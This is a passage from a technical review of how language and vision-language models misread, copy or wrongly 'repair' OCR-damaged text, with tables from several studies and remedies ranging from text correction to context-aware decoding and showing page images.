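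Lee and colleagues also compared the model's final-layer state just before it began to answer with its state for the unaltered page. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the two states were most alike, and the model restored about 19% of the words in that quarter. They conclude that this similarity controls rewriting, but it may be a result of the model's choice of word rather than its cause. The final layer is where the model settles on its next token, so if it is about to write the original word in both cases, its states should be similar anyway.

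### Fluent errors in Greek and Arabic

Unfamiliar text can also cause errors unrelated to restoring a word. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five open vision-language models with two traditional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, on Ancient Greek and Arabic. In the harshest version of their test, they scattered the letters of each sentence across its words and printed the result clearly. The table gives the typical rise in CER, in percentage points.

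| Change to the text | Vision-language models, Greek | Traditional, Greek | Vision-language models, Arabic | Traditional, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a different order | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.0 to 1.7 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
| Letters scattered | 12.6 to 42.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 | 10.6 to 26.2 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Changing the order of intact words did little harm, so the models depend more on familiar words than on familiar sentences. With scattered letters, even the best language model did worse than both traditional systems. Karamolegkou and colleagues did not count restored words. They consider the result consistent with correction towards real words, but note that the models might just be bad at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. This weakness probably accounts for much of the rise in errors, because scattered letters leave few words to restore.

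The two Qwen models were prompted to transcribe the page exactly and keep every character, but their error rates still rose by 42 and 17 points in Greek. Instructing a model to copy faithfully therefore does not guarantee that it will.

Spelling alone can't reveal an error when a word is misread as another real word. On real scans, this accounted for 27% of the language models' misread Greek words, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. In Arabic, the figures were 45%, 22% and 34%.

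To find out whether such errors came from the page, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each token t:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the text the model has already written. A gain of zero means the model would have been equally likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR 2 7B replaced one Greek word with another, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the token only about 1.2 times as likely (assuming natural logarithms). For Qwen3-VL 8B, the median gain was 1.97, so the image made the token about 7 times as likely. olmOCR's substitutions came largely from the preceding text, while Qwen3-VL's came from misreading the image.

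The same calculation works for a text document. If a model answers "Elias Thompson", an evaluator with access to token probabilities can compare the probability of that answer with and without the page. A gain near zero suggests that the model guessed or answered from memory, while a large gain suggests that it used the damaged letters and repaired them badly.

### Text that is too small to read

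A model sometimes has good reason to use its knowledge of language, because the letters are barely visible. Tang and Shin (2026) studied such text in *Hawkeye*. They had people film packaging, books and signs while walking backwards, so each video showed the same words at shrinking sizes. The sharp opening frame supplied the correct text for the later ones. Tang and Shin trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on these frames and named the result Hawkeye. Because nobody altered the words, the videos test whether a model can recover hard-to-read text, not whether it copies odd spellings faithfully.

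Training raised the share of words read correctly from 57% to 70% for the smaller model and from 61% to 70% for the larger. On frames with text no more than 20 pixels high, Hawkeye 8B scored 3.7 to 6.0 points higher than the three strongest commercial or large open models, including GPT-6 Astra.

The models did not become more careful about what they wrote after training. Tang and Shin measured the share of words in each transcription of small text that were absent from the correct text, excluding empty answers and outputs stuck in a loop. For the 4B model, the share was 27% both before and after training. For the 8B model, it rose from 21% to 25%, a difference that could be chance. These figures include ordinary misreadings as well as invented words.

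Only 6% of GPT-5's words were absent from the correct text, but it returned nothing for 14.5% of the frames. The prompt told every model to output nothing if it could see no legible text, so these blanks may have been the right response.

Training can also teach a model to guess. Tang and Shin used one transcription for all the frames of a training video, which they acknowledge may include text no longer visible in the last frames. Training then rewards a model for filling in that text from context, even though it isn't in the frame.

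One of their own examples shows the risk. From a photograph of a food label, the original Qwen3-VL 4B read only the heading and the calories. Hawkeye transcribed the entire panel, including 35 grams of carbohydrate in a 20-gram serving, and 5 grams of fibre listed as 2% of the daily value. The US daily value for fibre is 28 grams, so 5 grams is about 18%. The words on such a panel are almost the same on every package, so a language model can supply them from very little evidence. It can't reliably do this for the numbers, which vary between packages, but Hawkeye wrote them just as fluently.

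### Repair and invention

A model that recovers "Thornbury" from "Thombury" uses the same knowledge when it wrongly changes an unusual name into a common one. In the earlier calculation, the odds that "Thombury" stood for Thornbury were 20 to 1. A model that always corrects the name will be right in 20 cases out of 21, but it will be wrong on every page about someone who really was called Thombury. The errors therefore fall mainly on people with rare names or spellings, who may also be the hardest to trace by other means.

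Whether correction improves the answers overall depends on the documents. Let d be the share of odd-looking strings that are errors, r the share of those errors that the model repairs correctly, and f the share of genuine odd strings that it changes. Correction gives more right answers than literal copying if

d × r > (1 − d) × f

Suppose a model repairs 60% of errors and changes 30% of strings that look odd but are correct. In a poor scan of modern business letters, where 90% of the odd strings are errors, it fixes 54 of every 100 odd strings and spoils 3. In a well-transcribed seventeenth-century book, where only 10% are errors, it fixes 6 and spoils 27. Testing the model on only one of these collections would give a misleading picture of it.

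This count also doesn't reflect that users are less likely to notice a plausible wrong value, such as "7/02/2018", than copied garbled text such as "ODDEROKEN IZAFED". When Piryani and colleagues had a model correct finished answers without showing it the passage, containment fell further, probably because the model replaced damaged words with plausible but wrong ones.

A good test therefore needs pages where the odd string is an error and pages where it is genuine. One page could have "Captain Thombury" in the answer sentence and "Thornbury" in a legible caption. A second page could have "Thombury" throughout, with a note that the captain's family spelled the name with an m. A model that copies everything will fail on the first page, and one that corrects everything will fail on the second. To get both right, the model has to use the evidence on the page. Without the caption and the note,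 the pages would be identical, and no reader could tell which name was meant.

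## Reducing the failures: repairing documents, changing the reader, checking answers

A developer can repair a damaged document before the reader model receives it, change how the model reads, or check the answer before the user gets it. An error in the text affects every later step, which is a reason to start by repairing the document. However, the repair program is usually another language model, which can make wrong corrections.

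### Correcting the text first

Piryani and colleagues tested this on the 513 English questions with hand-corrected passages, which cover 83 paragraphs. They had Gemma 2 27B either correct each passage before answering from it, or answer from the raw OCR text and then correct its answer.

| What the model worked with | Exact match | Containment | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-corrected passage | 16.76 | 58.09 | 63.99 |
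| Raw OCR passage | 9.36 | 46.20 | 58.08 |
| Passage corrected by the model | 12.28 | 43.08 | 59.33 |
| Raw OCR passage, answer corrected by the model | 9.16 | 41.33 | 56.10 |

The paper states that correcting the passage raised all three scores, but containment fell by 3 points. Exact matches rose from 48 questions to 63, while answers containing the reference fell from 237 to 221. Perhaps cleaner passages led to shorter answers, which score better on exact match, while the corrections changed some names and phrases that the questions asked about. The fall in containment could also be due to chance. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 16 answers is significant only if no more than 66 answers in total gained or lost the reference, and the paper does not report that number.

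Correcting the finished answer lowered all three scores. A model that sees only "Thombury" can't look for a legible "Thornbury" elsewhere on the page.

### Why correction helped one archive and harmed another

Newer and larger models correct OCR text much better. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the output of five OCR systems, using 94 hand-transcribed snippets from Swiss newspapers dated 1762 to 2001. The table gives the character error rate (CER) for two of the models.

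| OCR system | Raw OCR | Corrected by Qwen3 32B | Corrected by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 10.88% | 7.63% | 3.41% |
| Tesseract | 9.34% | 9.09% | 6.34% |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 4.63% | 4.42% | 2.35% |
| Apple Vision | 3.66% | 4.80% | 2.46% |
| Google Document AI | 2.90% | 3.42% | 1.75% |

The best result, 1.53%, came from Google's OCR text corrected by Qwen3.7 Max. In one snippet, Tesseract had misread "à midi" (at noon) as "4 midi" and "l'impôt foncier" (land tax) as "Vimpét foneier", and Gemini 3 Pro corrected both.

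Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, got the opposite result with Spanish publications about the Visigoths. They had Qwen3 8B correct the text one paragraph at a time, and character accuracy (100% minus CER) fell in all five pipelines. Accuracy for Marker, the best extraction program, fell from 98.70% to 82.82%, and the other four lost between 6 and 28 points.

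Model size probably explains most of the difference. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that small models tend to add text instead of repairing it, and Gómez Rey and colleagues saw their model insert explanations even though the prompt forbade them. Their model also changed correct Latin into Spanish, such as "possessores" into "poseedores". The worst result was on clean scans, where Marker's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 51.66%, and the model must have added or dropped long stretches of text to cause such a large drop. Changing "possessores" to "poseedores" takes only 3 edits, so a 2,000-character page would need about 320 such changes, or roughly one for every word, to lose that much accuracy.

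Whether correction helps also depends on how many errors the OCR text has to begin with. In the Swiss study, Qwen3 32B improved the three noisiest sets of OCR text and made the two cleanest ones worse. If a corrector repairs half the wrong characters in a text with a CER of 10%, it can spoil up to 5.6% of the correct characters before it does net harm. For the same repair rate at Marker's CER of 1.3%, the limit is 0.66%.

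The instructions also differed. Konstantinidis and colleagues gave the models worked examples and explicit length limits. The prompt in the Spanish study contained rules but no examples, and one rule prohibited changing proper names except to correct accents. That rule protects the name of a captain who really was called Thombury, but it also prevents the model from repairing a damaged name. The Spanish study opens with a failure caused by such damage, in which a RAG system was asked whom Witeric deposed and answered "Liuva 11" because OCR had misread "Liuva II".

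A lower CER does not guarantee better answers. Konstantinidis and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash correct Apple's OCR text and compared answers to 384 questions with and without the correction, using ten passages for each question. A language model scored the answers mainly on whether they agreed factually with a reference. Correction raised the score from 63.6% to 65.9% with the strongest search setup, but the score stayed at 54.7% with search by meaning alone. When the system combined two search methods without a final ranking model, correction worsened the passage ranking but slightly improved the answers. The gains may be small because Gemini 3 Flash lowered the CER only from 3.66% to 2.94%. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that the reader model can often compensate for OCR errors, so correcting the text in advance matters less for question answering than for preservation.

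Correction also takes a lot of computing. The Swiss library's portal has more than 7.5 million scanned pages. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a page, a model would have to read more than 7.5 billion tokens and write about the same number. Correcting only the pages a search returns takes less computing, but users then have to wait for the correction. In either case, the developer should keep the raw text. The system can then compare the two versions to find the words the model changed, and flag any answer that contains one.

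### Going back to the image

If the original image exists, better OCR is often safer than guessing the words from bad text. On pages with several columns, Marker reached 98.13% character accuracy, compared with 84.66% for a pipeline that used Tesseract.

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) follows errors through a whole system. The system is a phone app that photographs a prescription and runs PaddleOCR on the image. A small language model, Gemma 3 270M, then lists the medications, and the app shows the user a card for each one that passes a set of checks. The test used 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, six typed and nine handwritten. The photographs contain 76 medications, 45 of them handwritten, counting each medication once per photograph.

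The original app found none of the 45, partly because of a programming error. The app cropped each line with an upright rectangle, so the OCR software received mostly blank space when the handwriting sloped. Fixing the error raised the number of drug names in the OCR text from 14 to 34.

Jayaraman then replaced Gemma with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. It found 24 of the 45 medications when working from the improved OCR text, without the app's image-quality check. It also made five wrong proposals, four of which were garbled versions of the right drug's name. When it first reread the relevant lines from the image, it found 41 and made no such errors. This result is the clearest evidence in the study that a remedy can reduce copied corruption.

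Reading the lines again slowed the app from about 12 seconds per photograph to 61, and its memory use rose from about 545 megabytes to 1.9 gigabytes. The results may also be too favourable, because Jayaraman wrote all the handwriting and chose the changes after seeing how the app failed on these photographs. A vision-language model can also silently correct an unusual spelling, so the new text still needs checking.

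### Finding the damage

A system that could identify damaged words could send only those words for correction or flag them in the answer. An ordinary grammar checker does not identify them reliably. Cho and colleagues ran one on documents before and after their typo attack. It marked about half of the originals as containing errors and, at a low typo rate, passed about a quarter of the attacked versions.

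Suppose 100 documents in a collection of 1,000 are damaged and the checker has the same error rates. It flags 75 damaged documents and 450 clean ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. Removing every flagged document would discard more than half the collection and still leave 25 damaged documents. Some of the originals probably contained small mistakes, so not every flag on them was a false alarm. But even an accurate filter would discard damaged pages on which the answer is still legible, leaving the reader model with no evidence.

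Grammar is also the wrong thing to check. "Captain Thombury surveyed the harbour in 1814" is a grammatical sentence.

OCR software usually reports how confident it is in its reading, but an average for the whole page can hide damage to the part that contains the answer. The prescription app rejected any photograph whose average confidence was below 0.87. That rule accepted 36 of the 49 photographs, including 15 with no readable drug name, and rejected 6 that did have one. Jayaraman compared it with a simpler rule that accepts a photograph if the software detects at least one prescription line. The simpler rule accepted 34 photographs, including 7 with no readable drug name, and rejected none that had one. With so few photographs, the difference could be chance, but it makes sense to check the part of the page that contains the answer.

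For a question-answering system, this means attaching a confidence score to each word. Running two OCR programs can also help, because one may read 1874 where the other reads 1814. Their disagreement shows that there is an error, which would be hidden in either text alone, although both programs may misread a badly worn digit in the same way.

### Telling the reader to repair and flag

Adding an instruction to the prompt costs almost nothing. For example:

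"This text may contain scanning errors. If the answer is damaged, give the most likely intended form and quote the text exactly as it appears. If more than one reading is plausible, give them all. Do not correct a number unless other evidence in the document supports the change."

Models don't follow such instructions reliably. Karamolegkou and colleagues found this with transcription, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found it with refusals. A developer therefore has to test the instruction on damaged names, intact names and genuinely unusual names.

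The test should count false flags as well as missed ones. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers come from damaged text. A model that flags 80% of these and 5% of the others produces 80 correct flags and 95 false ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong even though each error rate looks acceptable on its own.

### A stronger reader or a shorter text

A reader model may miss evidence in the text because it is too weak. After the prescription app's image problem was fixed, the text contained 34 of the 45 handwritten drug names, but Gemma 3 270M extracted only 2, often naming the clinic or the doctor instead. Qwen2-VL extracted 24 from the same text. The two models also used different prompt formats, so model size may not explain the whole gain.

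Giving the model less text to search can also help. In the original app, Jayaraman tried sending Gemma only the lines that looked like prescriptions, plus one line on either side. The number of medications found rose from 6 to 15 of 76. On one prescription, though, the shorter text led the model to answer "Cap." (for capsule) for all seven photographs. As with retrieval, there is also a risk that the selection step will leave out a line the model needs.

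### Training on damaged documents

Training can teach a model to use damaged pages. For each question q, the developer supplies a damaged document d′ and a target answer a, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

loss = −log p(a | d′, q; θ)

This raises the numerator of the GPR, which is the probability of the target answer when the document is damaged. Whether the model becomes more careful depends on the target answers.

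| Training page | Target answer | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Tbe harb0ur" near an intact "Elias Thornbury" | "Elias Thornbury" | Using legible evidence on a damaged page |
| "E1ias Thombury", with "Thornbury" in a caption | "Elias Thornbury", with the damaged text quoted | Repairing from evidence and flagging the change |
| "1B74", with no helpful context | "1874 or 1374; the second digit is unclear" | Admitting uncertainty |
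| "Thombury" throughout, with a note about the spelling | "Thombury" | Keeping a genuine odd spelling |

If the developer uses the original clean answer as the target on every page, the model also learns to write "1874" when it sees "1B74" without context. This rewards guessing, as some of Tang and Shin's training transcriptions may have done.

Cho and colleagues dismissed training on attacked documents as too expensive for models with more than a billion parameters. That now seems too pessimistic, since Tang and Shin trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard-to-read text. But a model trained on one kind of damage may learn to handle only that kind. Developers should therefore test on a different kind, such as real scans if they trained on keyboard typos, or another OCR program's output if they trained on Tesseract's errors.

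Developers often remove this kind of damage from training data. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built OCR correction tools for the many old books and periodicals in *Common Corpus*, an open collection of about 2 trillion tokens. Cleaner text is better for learning a language, but it gives a model fewer chances to learn how scanning distorts words. Keeping the raw text alongside the corrected text would provide ready-made training pairs.

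### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes how the model chooses each token and needs no training. Its purpose is to make the model rely more on the document and less on memory. The model computes each token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, once with the document and once without it. The method then combines them:

score(t) = (1 + a) × logit(t | d, q) − a × logit(t | q)

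*t* is a possible next token, *d* is the document, *q* is the question, and *a* sets the strength of the method. The formula is equivalent to taking the amount by which the document raised a token's logit, multiplying it by *a*, and adding the result to the ordinary logit. Tokens that became likely only because of the document therefore gain much more than tokens the model would have written anyway.

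The table shows two invented cases with a = 0.5. In the first, the name on the page is legible, but the model has a surveyor called Henry in its memory. In the second, the page has "Thombury", and the model has already written "Th".

| Case | Next token | Logit with document | Logit without document | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible name | "Elias", from the page | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
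| Legible name | "Henry", from memory | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| Damaged name | "orn", the clean spelling | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.10 |
| Damaged name | "omb", the corrupted spelling | 1.9 | −1.0 | 3.35 |

With the legible name, the method works as intended. Ordinary decoding would choose "Henry", and context-aware decoding chooses "Elias".

With the damaged name, the method turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the clean and corrupted spellings are the only two options, the model at first gives them probabilities of 52% and 48%. The method raises the corrupted spelling to 78%. Without this page, the model would almost never write "omb" after "Th", so the method treats the scanning error as strong evidence from the document. In this example, any value of a above about 0.04 makes the model copy the error.

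A method designed to reduce ignored evidence can therefore increase copied corruption. The calculation doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A developer could test for it by running a model with several values of a on two sets of pages, one with damage only outside the answer and one with damage inside it. If answers from memory become rarer on the first set while the copied-corruption rate rises on the second, the developer has to decide which error matters more. It may also be possible to use the method when the model chooses between people and turn it off when the model spells the chosen name.

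Jayaraman provides indirect evidence from a setting with the opposite effect, a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The original prescription app used the penalty to stop the model from copying an example drug in its instructions. Turning it off raised the number of medications found from 6 to 13 of 76. This may be because the penalty also discouraged the model from copying the real drug names in the prompt, but the study did not test this explanation. With the penalty off, the invented example drug also reappeared in seven of the model's outputs, although a later filter removed it each time.

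Like the GPR, context-aware decoding needs access to the model's token scores. It also requires a second computation for every token. When the document is long, this less than doubles the total computation, because the second prompt omits the document and is short.

### Checking the answer against the text

Before showing an answer to the user, a program can also search the document for it. The original prescription app kept a drug name only if the exact name appeared in the OCR text, on a line with a dose or a form such as "tablet". Together with other filters and the image-quality check, this rule reduced the cards naming a drug not on the prescription from 45 to 1, without removing any correct cards.

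Exact matching worked well at first because the model could find so few handwritten names anyway, but it became a problem once the OCR improved. In two cases, Gemma correctly wrote "Nitrofurantoin", but the OCR text had "Nitrofurantonin", so the app rejected the right name. Another model, Qwen3 0.6B, copied the OCR text's misspellings or joined them to the word for the dosage form, and the rule rejected 7 of its 11 nearly correct names.

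Jayaraman then tried a more tolerant rule. It ignores a leading "Tab" or "Cap", allows one edit in names of five to seven characters and two in longer ones, and requires an exact match for shorter names. The number of handwritten medications found rose from 1 to 3 of 45 with Gemma and from 3 to 7 with Qwen. But with Qwen, the rule also accepted the garbled name "CETI R121 NE".

The harbour example shows why neither rule can reliably separate good answers from bad ones.

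| Word in the OCR text | Word on the paper page | Model's answer | Exact match | Tolerant match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thombury" | "Thornbury" | "Thombury" (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Thombury" | "Thornbury" | "Thornbury" (right) | Rejects | Accepts |
| "Thombury" | "Thornbury" | "Thompson" (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Marsh" | "Marsh" | "March" (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts |
| "1814" | "1874" | "1814" (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts |
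| "1814" | "1874" | "1874" (right) | Rejects | Rejects |

Both rules accept a perfect copy of an error, because they compare the answer with the damaged text. Exact matching also rejects every repair. It catches names that the model recalls from memory and that appear nowhere on the page, but it makes copying the safest behaviour for the model. A list of known drug names, which Jayaraman suggests but did not test, would catch nonsense such as "CETI R121 NE" but not one real drug name in place of another.

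Designers should be especially careful about letting a checking program change an answer. The prescription app replaced the model's dosing details with numbers found within 50 characters of the drug name, and sometimes took them from the next medication's line. In three versions of the app, this step caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on correctly named drugs. In the new app, limiting the search to each drug's own line reduced such errors from 12 to 3.

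The study can't show how often models copy corrupted text, because its scoring allows small spelling differences and so counts a copied misspelling as correct if it is close to the real drug name.

### Declining to answer and showing the page

A system can decline to answer when the evidence looks too weak. This prevents some errors but also withholds correct answers. The new prescription app kept the confidence threshold of 0.87 and found 20 of the 45 handwritten medications. Without the threshold, it would have found 41. It named no wrong drug either way. Of the 21 medications the threshold withheld, 3 had a wrong frequency or duration, and the study found no error in the other 18.

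Fifteen prescriptions are too few to show how often the threshold would prevent a wrong drug name. If one prescription in ten led to a wrong name, a sample of 15 would contain no such errors about 21% of the time. The app could decline more selectively. If a photograph shows two legible medications and one illegible one, the app could list the two and say that it could not read the third. Rejecting the whole photograph loses both correct answers, while leaving out the third without comment could make the user think the list is complete.

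Some OCR errors, such as 1814 for 1874, can't be detected from the text alone. Of the remedies discussed here, only showing users the original image lets them catch such an error without a second reading or record. Showing the OCR text beside the answer would only repeat the mistake.

The Swiss newspaper system stores the position of each text segment on its page, and its prototype interface lets users open the source documents behind an answer. Konstantinidis and colleagues did not measure how often users found errors this way. Many people will not open a source when the answer looks plausible, so an interface should automatically display an image of the relevant line for names, dates and amounts. Researchers could test this by planting known OCR errors and counting how many people notice them when they see the image, when they have only a link to it, and when they have neither. The main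 drawbacks are the storage needed for the images and positions, and the time users spend checking.

### Which remedy suits which failure

| Remedy | Ignored evidence | Copied corruption | Wrong silent correction | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better OCR or a second reading of the image | Helps if damage had hidden the context | Helps | Gives the model less to guess, but a vision-language model may add its own corrections | Time and memory |
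| Correction by a large language model | May restore words that link the answer to the question | Helps when the repairs are right | Can cause it | Processing every page; keep the raw text |
| Grammar checker as a filter | Can discard legible evidence | Misses many errors | No direct effect | Many false alarms |
| Instruction to repair and flag | Little direct effect | May help | Makes changes visible if the model obeys | False flags |
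| Stronger reader or shorter text | Helps | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | More computing, or lost context |
| Training on damaged documents | May help | May help | Can cause it if the targets reward guessing | Training data and computing |
| Context-aware decoding | May help | Can increase it | May reduce it, but also discourages right repairs | Needs logits and extra computing |
| Exact matching | Catches answers found nowhere in the text | Accepts it | Blocks right and wrong repairs | Lost correct answers |
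| Tolerant matching | Catches most answers unlike anything in the text | Accepts it | Blocks only large changes | Lets some garbled or similar names through |
| Declining to answer | Can increase it by withholding legible answers | Helps when the damage is visible | Helps when the model would otherwise guess | Lost correct answers |
| Showing the page image | Lets the user catch it | Lets the user catch it | Lets the user catch it | Storage and the user's time |
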